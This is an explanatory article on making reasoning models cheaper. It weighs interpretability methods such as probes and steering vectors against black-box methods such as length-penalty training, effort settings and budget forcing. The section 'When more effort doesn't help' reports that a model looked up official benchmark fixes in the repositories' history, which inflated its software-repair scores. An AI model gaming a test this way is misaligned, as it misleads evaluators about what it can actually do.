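# How much interpretability adds to the efficiency of reasoning models beyond black-box engineering

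## What is being compared, and how an added gain is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This written working, called a chain of thought, can run to many pages. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download. These models do better than their predecessors on mathematics, programming and science, but they cost more to run because every step of the working takes computing time. Engineers therefore try to shorten the working. Some of their methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Others, such as a cap on length or a training reward that shrinks as the working grows, need no knowledge of the model's internals. It is an open question how much interpretability adds to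 what these simpler methods already achieve.

### What the reasoning costs

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Reasoning tokens make up the chain of thought, which comes before the answer, so they add to both the user's wait and the cost of the response. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which are billed as output although customers never see them. The guide also describes an effort setting for how much reasoning the model should do, with levels that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max".

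Spending more on reasoning can improve accuracy. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered 53.0% of questions correctly with its reasoning switched off and 77.1% with it on, using the same weights. Switching reasoning on also increased the average response from 1,943 tokens to 8,728.

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) collected runs of reasoning models on seven benchmarks and found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running the model. Benchmarks overstate this share somewhat, since they mostly consist of short questions with short answers. In the DeepSeek-R1 production traffic that *ServeGen* (2025) analyses, the reasoning was on average up to four times as long as the answer, or about four fifths of the output. Input also adds to the cost of a request. *A Year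 in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most requests contained more input than output, especially for a model whose traffic looked like coding and agent work. Halving the reasoning in that traffic would reduce the total cost by less than half.

### Overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give a simple example in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*. They gave Qwen3-32B the ratio and the sum of two present ages and asked for Allen's age in ten years. The model wrote 1,060 reasoning tokens before giving the correct answer, 109. They also interrupted the reasoning at several points and requested a trial answer, which is a short answer showing what the model would reply if it had to stop there. The trial answer was 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109 every time from 512 onwards, so roughly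 the second half of the reasoning did not change the answer.

Estimates of how common this is depend on where the count starts. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from the step where the trial answer first matches the model's final answer, right or wrong. Across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after that step. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) requested 16 trial answers at each of many points along a chain and counted from the earliest point where the share of correct answers peaked. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of the reasoning came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9 percentage points lower than at the peak.

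Those 9 points probably overstate the harm, because Guan and colleagues chose the best of many noisy measurements after the fact, and some of those peaks will be due to luck. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoided that kind of selection. They took every measured point at which a small DeepSeek model held a correct answer, regardless of how its chain later ended, and found that continuing lost 3.6 points on average, with most of the loss in a few problems. In six larger comparisons, chains still running at a given length mostly kept or improved their answers. Overthinking is therefore mainly wasteful and only occasionally spoils an answer.

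Reasoning models also waste effort unevenly. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes overthinking as a mismatch between effort and difficulty, in which models write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reason too little about hard ones. A method that could distinguish simple problems from hard ones would have an advantage over one that shortens all chains uniformly, and examining the model's internals might help make that distinction.

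### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. Each of these vectors is called a hidden state, or activation. Hidden states carry the information the model has computed so far that bears on the next token, including information that never appears in the text.

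A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Don't Overthink It*, describe how one is built to tell whether the current answer is right. The researchers split chains of thought into chunks and request a trial answer at the end of each chunk. They mark each trial answer correct or incorrect, and pair the mark with the hidden state at the chunk's last token. A small neural network then learns to predict the mark from the hidden state. When the model is in use, the system ends the reasoning as soon as the predicted probability passes a threshold. Ending a chain on a signal of this sort is called early exit. (Many papers use the word "probe" for the request for a trial answer too, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

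It matters what the probe has learned to predict. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that the model's final answer will be right. Zhou and colleagues point out that this estimate isn't enough to decide whether to stop, because the answer available now might have a 60% or an 85% chance of being right. The decision depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and a probe of final correctness estimates only one of them.

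A steering vector has the same length as the model's hidden state, and the operator adds it to the hidden states during generation to shift the model's behaviour. A common way to find one is to collect hidden states from two sets of examples, such as concise and rambling reasoning chains, and subtract the rambling average from the concise one. Adding a suitable multiple of the difference should make the model write more concisely, but too large a multiple can damage the text.

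### Where the line runs

A black-box method uses only prompts, outputs, output probabilities, token counts, or ordinary training on rewards and examples. Examples include effort settings and a static budget, which is one fixed limit on reasoning tokens for every question. An interpretability-derived method bases its signal or intervention on an analysis of hidden states, attention, or other internals. Probes and steering vectors are the main examples.

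Early exit based on output probabilities is one of two kinds of method that are hard to classify as black-box or interpretability-based. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a stopping rule can treat a high probability on the trial answer as a sign of confidence. The rule counts as black-box because these probabilities are the model's raw output, and using them requires no theory of how the model computed them. However, outside customers may not have access to them. Dong and colleagues worked with open-weight models because they needed the token probabilities of every trial answer.

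Probes are the other awkward case. A probe is a classifier trained on a model's hidden states, so it requires access to the inside of the model, but it can work without anyone understanding the mechanism. The researcher supplies labelled examples and the training finds a pattern. The idea is also not unique to interpretability. Dong and colleagues recall that by 2016 engineers were attaching classifiers to the middle layers of neural networks so that easy inputs could exit early. Counting probes as interpretability-derived is therefore generous to interpretability. If they still add little, the contribution of understanding must be even smaller, while a critic could fairly attribute a large gain to access rather than understanding.

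### The increment

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research. Ending a chain of thought at token 512 is a concrete decision, but it may be no better than the one an engineer would have made with a token counter. The relevant measure here is therefore counterfactual impact, the difference between the outcome with a method and the outcome without it.

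Dong and colleagues turned this into a quantity, which they call the increment. They compare a learned stopping rule with a static budget. The same idea works for any method if the static budget gives way to the best alternative available. Write C for the average cost of a question when the model reasons without restriction, and c for the average cost with a method in place. The saving is S = 1 − c/C. The increment is

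Δ = S(method) − S(best alternative),

with both savings taken at the same tolerated loss of accuracy. A positive Δ means that the method pays for itself against the alternative, and a negative one means that the alternative was the better choice.

The comparison needs a condition on accuracy because any method can save more by accepting more errors. Dong and colleagues limit the share of lost questions, which the model answers correctly if it finishes reasoning but incorrectly if the rule stops it early. This is stricter than limiting the drop in accuracy. If a rule loses 5 questions in 100 but gains 2 that the model would have got wrong with further reasoning, accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points, while the share of lost questions is 5%.

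Papers more often quote the saving against unrestricted reasoning, which overstates what a method contributes because long chains contain so much waste that almost any cut removes some of it. Across 15 pairings of model and task, Dong and colleagues' learned rule, which reads only the model's outputs, saved 22.7% of tokens on average, only 2.2 percentage points more than the 20.5% saved by the static budget. Guan and colleagues similarly object that comparisons with unrestricted reasoning don't show how much waste there was to remove, or how close a method came to the best possible stopping points.

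The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens to answer a question when it reasons freely, and both methods below lose the same small share of correct answers.

| | Tokens | Saving against unrestricted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted reasoning | 10,000 | – |
| Static budget | 7,000 | 30% |
| Probe on hidden states | 6,500 | 35% |

The probe's headline saving is 35%. Its increment is 5 percentage points, because the operator could have saved the other 30 by setting a limit. For an operator who already has that limit, the probe reduces token use from 7,000 to 6,500, a cut of 7.1%. All three figures correctly describe the same probe, but a 7.1% saving is a different claim from a 35% saving, even if a company with very high spending might welcome it.

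The static budget is also a weak baseline. A company that trains its own models can train them to be brief, and if that saves more than a static budget does, the probe adds correspondingly less. The probe's gain over a static budget is therefore an upper limit on its gain over the best alternative.

### Three counterfactual questions

"What does the method add?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ.

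- Does the method beat the best alternative, if an operator can use only one of them?
- Does it add anything to the alternative when both run together?
- Would a lab have reached the same gain anyway, and how much later?

The increment shows only which method is better when used alone. A method that does worse alone can still add savings when combined with the other. A static budget trims the longest chains, while a probe may end short chains on easy questions, so their savings partly add up. But if the probe in the invented example stopped only chains that the budget would have cut at the same place, the savings would overlap entirely, and running both would save no more than the better of the two. Only an experiment that runs both can show how much the savings overlap, and the most important such experiment applies internal methods to a model already trained to be brief.

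The question about timing concerns research, not operation. Suppose interpretability researchers find a way to save those 500 tokens, and ordinary training would have saved the same 500 nine months later. Interpretability's added gain is then nine months of cheaper answers, plus whatever people did with the money saved in the meantime. No benchmark measures this delay. The evidence has to come from the record of who found what first, what companies deploy, and how fast black-box methods are improving, so any answer will be a very uncertain judgement.

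### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs every method on the same model and the same questions. Percentage savings from different papers aren't directly comparable because models differ in how much reasoning they waste. Guan and colleagues found that the share of reasoning after the accuracy peak ranged from 41.1% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for one of the Qwen3 models. A 40% saving would therefore be far more impressive on GPT-OSS-20B than on that Qwen3 model.

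The baselines need as much tuning as the method being tested. When Dong and colleagues chose the static budget from only 14 possible lengths instead of a fine grid, it saved 2.7 points less on average and up to 7 points less in the worst case. That difference is as large as many of the gains being measured, and a researcher could produce it without noticing by trying only a few round numbers for the budget but a hundred thresholds for the probe.

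A comparison should count all overhead, including the tokens used by trial answers, and how an experimenter counts those tokens can decide the result. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, Dong and colleagues' learned rule with Qwen3-8B saved 45.7%, against 34.1% for the static budget, when they counted the tokens the trial answers actually used. When they counted each trial answer as the maximum of 48 tokens, the rule's saving fell to 23.8%, while the static budget's barely changed because it requests only one trial answer. The overhead also depends on how the model is accessed. A company that runs its own model can keep the processed reasoning in memory and branch off from it, but a customer using an interface without such a memory must resend the whole chain for each trial answer, at roughly a quarter of the output price per token. Probes on hidden states avoid most of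 these requests, but training them requires labelled questions. Waiting time should also be counted, though Zhu and Li (2025) note in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* that most studies leave it out because it depends so much on the hardware.

Finally, the test set should include both easy and hard questions. Easy problems make every method look better, since the model has often finished the useful reasoning early. Guan and colleagues found that 78.8% of the reasoning came after the accuracy peak on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, compared with 57.2% on AIME, a harder competition. An average over a mixed set can also hide the damage to hard questions, which are the reason for paying for a reasoning model. If 90 out of 100 questions are easy and a method causes new errors on 3 of the 10 hard ones, overall accuracy drops by only 3 points,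 which can look tolerable.

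## Training a model to reason in fewer tokens

Training a model to be brief is a harder baseline to beat than a static budget. The training needs only the text of the answers, their length and a check on whether they are correct.

### From sampled answers to an update

Reasoning models learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Most work on shortening chains uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. A checker gives each answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To encourage brevity, the developer then subtracts a length penalty, which grows with the number of tokens. GRPO converts each resulting reward R into an advantage,

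A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and adjusts the model so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of the others less so. An answer can gain only by beating other answers to the same question.

In this invented example, the penalty is 0.3 points per 8,000 tokens and the group has four answers.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
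|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.925 | +1.14 |
| Correct | 6,000 | 0.775 | +0.84 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.075 | −0.84 |
| Wrong | 6,000 | −0.225 | −1.14 |

Training rewards correctness first and uses length only to break ties, favoring the shorter answer. This applies to wrong answers too, so the model learns to prefer short wrong answers to long wrong ones, which turns out to be dangerous.

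### The shape of the penalty

Write c for the correctness score (1 or 0), ℓ for the number of tokens and L for a fixed reference length. The table uses the linear penalty,

R = c − αℓ/L,

where α sets how much length matters. Every token costs the same, whether or not the answer is right. A developer can restrict the length term to correct answers by turning it into a bonus for brevity:

R = c + αc(1 − ℓ/L).

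A wrong answer now scores zero at any length, so a model that is still struggling with a question loses nothing by thinking longer.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a gentler curve to train a small coding agent at Microsoft Research. An agent works in many steps, calling tools such as a command line along the way, and some tasks need far more steps than others. A successful attempt of n tokens receives

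R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N,

where N is a free allowance. Below N there is no reward for being shorter, so the penalty doesn't squeeze answers that are already brief. Above N, each doubling costs the same amount, about 0.69α, whether the agent goes from N to 2N tokens or from 2N to 4N. The price of one more token therefore falls as the attempt gets longer. Failed attempts get zero, and attempts that solve the task but run into a limit on length, turns or time get 0.5.

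Kim and colleagues added this penalty in the third of five rounds of training, because increasingly long attempts were making further training expensive. On a fixed set of 500 tasks, average output fell from 16,300 tokens after the second round to 13,200 after the third, while the share of tasks solved kept rising. By the fifth round, average output had risen to 19,300 tokens. Each round also brought new training tasks, and the fifth doubled the number of turns the agent could take, so these figures don't isolate the penalty's effect. They do show that a length penalty doesn't always make a model briefer over a whole training run, since here it mostly slowed the growth.

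The crudest penalty is truncation:

R = c if ℓ ≤ L, and R = 0 if ℓ > L.

Truncation gives a score of zero to any answer that runs past a token limit, even if the model was about to reach the correct answer. Training this way takes less compute because generation stops at the limit, but the method had a poor reputation because models trained with it often lost accuracy.

### Why the recipe mattered more than the penalty

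In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated why truncation had performed so badly. They trained two small DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Under ordinary GRPO, answers got shorter but accuracy kept falling. They attributed the fall in accuracy to the optimisation and made three changes.

- Truncation makes rewards noisy, because many answers suddenly score zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of one small group then distorts the advantages. Liu and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.
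- GRPO ignores a token when an update would change its probability by too much. The tokens it ignored in this way were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and the model's outputs became too uniform. Raising the upper limit on these changes kept the outputs varied.
- Early in training, about half of the questions scored zero on all 16 answers, mostly because every answer ran over the limit. Later, nearly 40% scored full marks on all 16. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds of question and drew replacements, so that each group had right and wrong answers to compare.

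With these changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, or 69%, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five test sets. The smaller model's responses shrank by 77%, and its accuracy also rose. On a set of hard competition problems, the larger model's time per response fell from 93 seconds to 24.

Liu and colleagues then replaced truncation with more elaborate penalties in the same recipe. The resulting models used more tokens and were more accurate, or used fewer and were less accurate, but none was clearly better than the models trained with truncation. One of these penalties, Laser, had also been used to train a published model under an older recipe, and it did better under the new one. Because these comparisons vary the penalty and the recipe separately, they are good evidence that the recipe was the bottleneck, at least for a 7-billion-parameter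 model on mathematics.

The result leaves many fewer tokens for other methods to save. Even a stopping rule that removed half of the remaining 2,405 tokens would save only about 16% of the tokens the model originally used.

The result is less certain for stronger models. On an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, the recipe cut length by about 55%, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attributed the loss to public training problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling those down and adding them to the original model. The resulting model still cut length by 46%.

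They also tried adjusting the limit to the difficulty of the question. If the model already solved a question more than half the time, they cut the limit for that question from 4,000 tokens to 2,000. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by another 10%, but its AIME accuracy fell by 1.7 points. They measured difficulty by the model's success rate in training, so a developer can teach a model to treat easy and hard questions differently without using any signal from inside the model.

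A penalty can also target particular tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* describes a training method that compares each token's log probability with the average for its answer. It treats stretches of relatively high probability as the core of the reasoning, and one version penalizes the remaining tokens more heavily once an answer exceeds its budget. This version cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's output from 6,252 tokens per answer to 1,476, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. However, the accuracy comparison favors the trained model because the evaluation cut every answer off at 8,192 tokens. The untrained model's AIME answers averaged 7,737 tokens, so many of them must have hit the cap before they finished.

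### How a penalty can wreck a model

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B under 11 rewards and checked for collapse, a sharp fall in both length and accuracy. Under the linear penalty on all answers, the model's length on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to 561, and its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.0%.

Their explanation starts with groups in which every answer is wrong. Suppose such a group has two answers, of 3,900 and 4,100 tokens. Under the penalty in the invented example, their rewards are −0.146 and −0.154, almost the same. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny, and the advantages come out as +1 and −1. A mistake that is 200 tokens shorter gets about as strong a push as a correct answer would get over a wrong one. Repeated over thousands of updates, this teaches the model to write less on exactly the questions it can't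 solve. (Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as growing without limit. By their own proof, the advantage in a group of two is always exactly 1. What grows is the effect of each token of difference.)

All eight of the paper's methods that applied a continuous penalty to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that penalised only correct answers or used a simple threshold. The cause is less clear than these counts suggest. The one collapse among the six was a run that penalised only correct answers, which ended at 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens. A second run with the same reward and a different random seed counted as stable, finishing at 84.4% on MATH-500, yet it fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on the harder OlympiadBench. The runs meant to isolate the effect of penalising wrong answers also have a problem. As printed, their formula makes the deduction for a wrong answer smaller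 as the answer gets longer, the reverse of what the paper's explanation assumes.

Lee and colleagues' remedy gives a bonus to correct answers that are short compared with a moving average of the lengths of recent correct answers. The bonus grows slowly while accuracy holds and shrinks faster when accuracy drops. Training with it cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62%, but training on correctness alone, with no length term, had already cut them by 26%, so the bonus doesn't account for all of the 62%. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.4%, though on the hardest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

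### Learning from shorter examples, or skipping the reasoning

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher, which can be a larger model or the student itself. To distil for brevity, a developer collects several correct reasoning chains for each question, keeps the short ones, and trains the student to reproduce them token by token. Liu and colleagues describe one project that searched for concise chains written by large models, and another that trained a model on a mix of its own shortened and full-length chains so that it learned to skip steps.

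Fine-tuning on examples is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it may save fewer tokens. The evidence for this is weak, because Liu and colleagues' comparison included only one model trained this way, on examples of checking whether a solution was right. Its responses were 29% shorter than those of the original 7-billion-parameter model, and its AIME accuracy was about 4 points lower. DLER, starting from the same original model, shortened responses by 69%.

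In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own reasoning chains and learns to bring its probabilities for each possible next token closer to the teacher's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using this method to combine more than ten specialist models into one. DeepSeek had trained separate specialists for different reasoning modes, with different length penalties and context limits. Distillation for brevity can therefore be combined with length penalties by using a penalty to train the teacher.

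Some questions need no written reasoning. AdaptThink, one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to skip the reasoning on simpler questions. Comparing answers within a group suits this well, because when the group includes answers with and without reasoning, a small bonus for skipping it favours the direct answers if both kinds are right. If only the reasoned answers are right, correctness outweighs the bonus and the model learns to keep reasoning.

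The savings fall where one would expect. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AdaptThink halved the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH, from 3,999 tokens to 2,005, but reduced them by only 23% on AIME, to 10,250. DLER got AIME down to 3,230. A model that has learned only whether to think still overthinks once it starts. AdaptThink also lost about 2 points of accuracy on each of these sets. (Comparisons between AdaptThink and early exit come with the evidence on probes.)

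### One model, many levels of effort

All of these methods train one habit of reasoning into the model, but customers want to choose how much it reasons. L1, a method Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in 2025, trained a model to satisfy an explicit length constraint. Commercial effort settings are looser, letting customers request more or less reasoning but leaving the exact amount to the model.

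DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of how to train such a setting. DeepSeek-V4 had three modes, each with its own training. Its successor has a scale from 1 to 100, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains. During training, the system prompt states the effort value b, and the model writes several answers to each question at each of a few effort values. The algorithm compares an answer only with others to the same question at the same effort, so a short low-effort answer never has to compete with a long high-effort one. The length term in the reward is

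r = −min{C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm},

with k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ).

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length and b_min is the lowest effort value used in training. The coefficient k(b) sets how heavily length is penalized. It equals k₀ at the lowest effort, so k₀ sets the overall strength of the penalty. It then decays exponentially, falling to about 37% of its previous value each time b rises by τ. A smaller τ makes the effort levels differ more. C_max caps the total deduction, so tokens past that point don't lower the reward further. If the cap is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, even an extremely long correct answer scores better than a wrong one.

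The exponential form has a purpose. Let p(ℓ) be the chance of solving a particular problem with ℓ reasoning tokens. The best length is the point where one more token adds as much to the chance of success as it costs in penalty:

p′(ℓ) = k(b) / L_norm.

DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of further tokens also dies away exponentially, so that p′(ℓ) ≈ a · exp(−ℓ/s), where a and s depend on the problem. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

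ℓ* ≈ s · ln(a · L_norm / k₀) + (s/τ)(b − b_min).

Both exponentials disappear, and the preferred length ℓ* rises linearly with effort. The slope is s/τ, so a problem on which reasoning stays useful for longer (a large s) gets more extra tokens from the same increase in effort. DeepSeek presents this as a motivation for the formula and doesn't claim that measured lengths must follow the line. They may deviate from it because, for instance, the effort instruction changes how the model approaches a problem, or because agents take varying numbers of turns.

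The measurements agree with the general idea. Between effort 25 and effort 100, responses on eight reasoning benchmarks grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.1. On AIME 2026 they went from 4,600 tokens to 11,400, or about 90 extra tokens per point of effort. On MathArena Apex, a set of exceptionally hard competition problems, they went from 29,100 to 86,100, or about 760 per point. Accuracy changed as follows. (DeepSWE consists of long software-engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench of tasks at a command line.)

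| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Effort values between 60 and 80 achieve most of the top accuracy with less than half of the tokens, while the final increase to 100 makes agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement. When DeepSeek ran the model inside three different agent programs, output always grew with effort, but success had plateaus and dips at intermediate values in most of the tests. Since September 2026, DeepSeek has sold the setting in three tiers: low (50), high (75) and max (100).

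Reflection, an American AI company, trained its first open-weight model, Beam, in a similar way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the effort value sets a token budget for each attempt. An attempt that exhausts its budget is truncated and gets no credit for correctness, and a linear penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct attempts. On DeepSWE at an effort of 512, a checkpoint 79% through training solved 35% of tasks, and the final model solved 41%. The trained checkpoints also solved more tasks than the model before reinforcement learning at similar output lengths. However, training also taught Beam a great deal about software engineering, and Reflection added harder tasks between those two checkpoints, so it is unclear how much of the efficiency gain came from the length penalty.

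Both companies penalize failed attempts for their length. Every run that did this in Lee and colleagues' experiments collapsed, but neither company's model did. One possible reason is that DeepSeek describes subtracting the group mean from the rewards and doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, two wrong answers of nearly equal length would have advantages close to zero. Another possible reason is that the companies' models are hundreds of times larger than Qwen3-1.7B. The collapse is probably a risk of one common training setup rather than of length penalties in general.

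*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other developers' methods. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt. Training for the Kimi K3 model penalised it for exceeding a budget set for each problem, while training for the Inkling model combined a continuous effort value with a penalty per token.

Anthropic's Claude models also have an effort setting, along with a feature called adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. Citing Anthropic's documentation, Sun and colleagues note that effort also changes how much Claude plans and how many tools it calls. They outline how five open-weight model families implement effort, but not how Claude does, and they observe that developers sometimes disclose their methods only in part. A length penalty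 that varies with effort would be an obvious way to train this behaviour, but it is only a guess that Anthropic uses one.

### When more effort doesn't help

In an October 2026 study, Sun and colleagues mainly set out to measure what customers gain from the extra effort. They ran eight models, including several from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Claude Sonnet 5, at every available effort level on four benchmarks. At higher effort, the models usually solved more tasks in total but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, raising GPT-5.6-sol from "high" to "xhigh" let it solve five more tasks but made it fail eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

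Chance may explain why a model sometimes fails at a higher effort level on a task it solves at a lower one. A model's answers vary from run to run, and Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at both levels, the lower level will succeed and the higher one fail in 16% of comparisons. When they repeated one benchmark four times, they found such reversals at rates comparable to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that extra effort makes models worse at particular tasks, although it does show that a customer who pays for more effort on a single run may still get a worse result.

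The findings on cost are firmer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. For GPT-5.6-sol, the average cost of such tasks in a set of software repairs rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The increase came partly from longer reasoning and partly from a doubling of the number of steps, each of which reprocesses the growing history. Turning reasoning off could also add steps and raise the cost. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much. For agents, the number of reasoning tokens saved is therefore a poor guide to the money saved.

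Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort was also spurious, because the original version of the software-repair benchmark left the official fixes in the repositories' history. GPT-5.6-sol looked them up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

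Sun and colleagues conclude that customers should choose the effort level for each task. Their simplest policy starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if a check finds the result wrong. It matched or beat always using the highest effort on every model and benchmark, with median savings of 25% on AIME and 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions. But the policy gets a second attempt after each failure, which the constant setting does not, and it needs a reliable way to check the answer, which many real tasks lack.

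When asked to choose their own effort level after reading the task, the models did no better overall than with randomly assigned levels. Training has given these models effort settings that work on average, but they can't yet choose the right one from the question alone. A signal during reasoning that showed whether more reasoning would help could still save many tokens.

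## Cutting reasoning short without looking inside the model

An operator who can't retrain a model can still cut its reasoning short. The simplest way is to set a limit in advance. The operator can also monitor the output and stop the model when there are signs that its answer has stopped changing.

### Forcing an end, or delaying it

Open reasoning models typically write a special marker when they finish thinking, and then give their answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this marker to control how long a model reasoned, a technique they called budget forcing. They tried it on a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 worked examples. When the reasoning reached a chosen limit, they inserted the marker themselves, and the model answered based on its reasoning so far. To prolong the reasoning, they blocked the marker and inserted "Wait" instead.

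In one example, the model was asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It counted two and was about to finish, but after "Wait" was inserted, it reread the question and found the third. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, inserting "Wait" repeatedly raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into a loop.

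Later evidence for prolonging the reasoning is weak. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, and that the apparent link between more reasoning and better answers came mostly from runs that cut reasoning short. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes the same technique on a small Qwen model trained to reason within 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but the extra tokens didn't restore the gains that longer reasoning normally gives.

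Only the forced ending saves tokens. It sets a static budget for reasoning, which users of Alibaba's Qwen3 models can adjust as a "thinking budget". Forcing an answer at the limit makes a large difference because a model can often answer correctly long before it would finish. In *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens on AMC competition problems but could typically give the correct answer after 830 if prompted. The budget must also leave room for the answer. *Budget Internalization* allows 120 tokens for an AIME answer, 16 for a multiple-choice science answer and 1,024 for a program.

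A single limit on reasoning length can't suit every question. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut off a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning after 20% of its steps. Of the questions the model originally answered correctly, 60.8% stayed correct on MATH-500, but only 35.1% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

A static budget also mainly cuts off chains that have already gone wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues tried resampling each answer until its reasoning fit under a limit, and found that accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suggest that short chains are often on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Token count alone doesn't show which of those long chains would have recovered.

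### Asking for brevity and banning words

A prompt such as "Use at most k tokens" takes almost no effort to add and can be used with any model, but models don't reliably stay within the limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt, their model, s1, stayed within it in only two of five test runs. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps. Prompting it to think for a short or a long time worked somewhat better.

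Chain of Draft is a prompt that asks for only a few words per reasoning step. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, tested it as a baseline for their own method, in which a second model guides the reasoning with short phrases. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, the prompt cut token use by 15% and left accuracy about the same. On the easier MATH-500, it cut token use by 35%, but accuracy fell from 97.2% to 62.6%. Brevity alone seems unlikely to hurt the easier problems so much more, so some of the loss may come from badly formatted answers. Either way, an operator would need to test such a prompt on each kind of task.

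Another approach is to ban the words that introduce second thoughts. NoWait, from *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), starts from words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Its developers ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and built a list of 15 banned words from the most frequent ones. As Yue and colleagues explain, the system gives each banned word a large negative score before the model picks its next token, so the model almost never writes it. A gentler variant only lowers the scores of words that switch to a new line of thought.

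The ban requires no trial answers or stopping rule. But it removes the word that led s1 to find the third r, although a model can still correct itself using other words.

An operator can also skip the reasoning by starting the response with an empty thinking section. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) found that this cut a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output on MATH-500 by 81%, while accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. The 32-billion-parameter version kept its accuracy on MATH-500 but wrote 2.5% more tokens, apparently because it moved its reasoning into the answer.

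### Watching for the answer to settle

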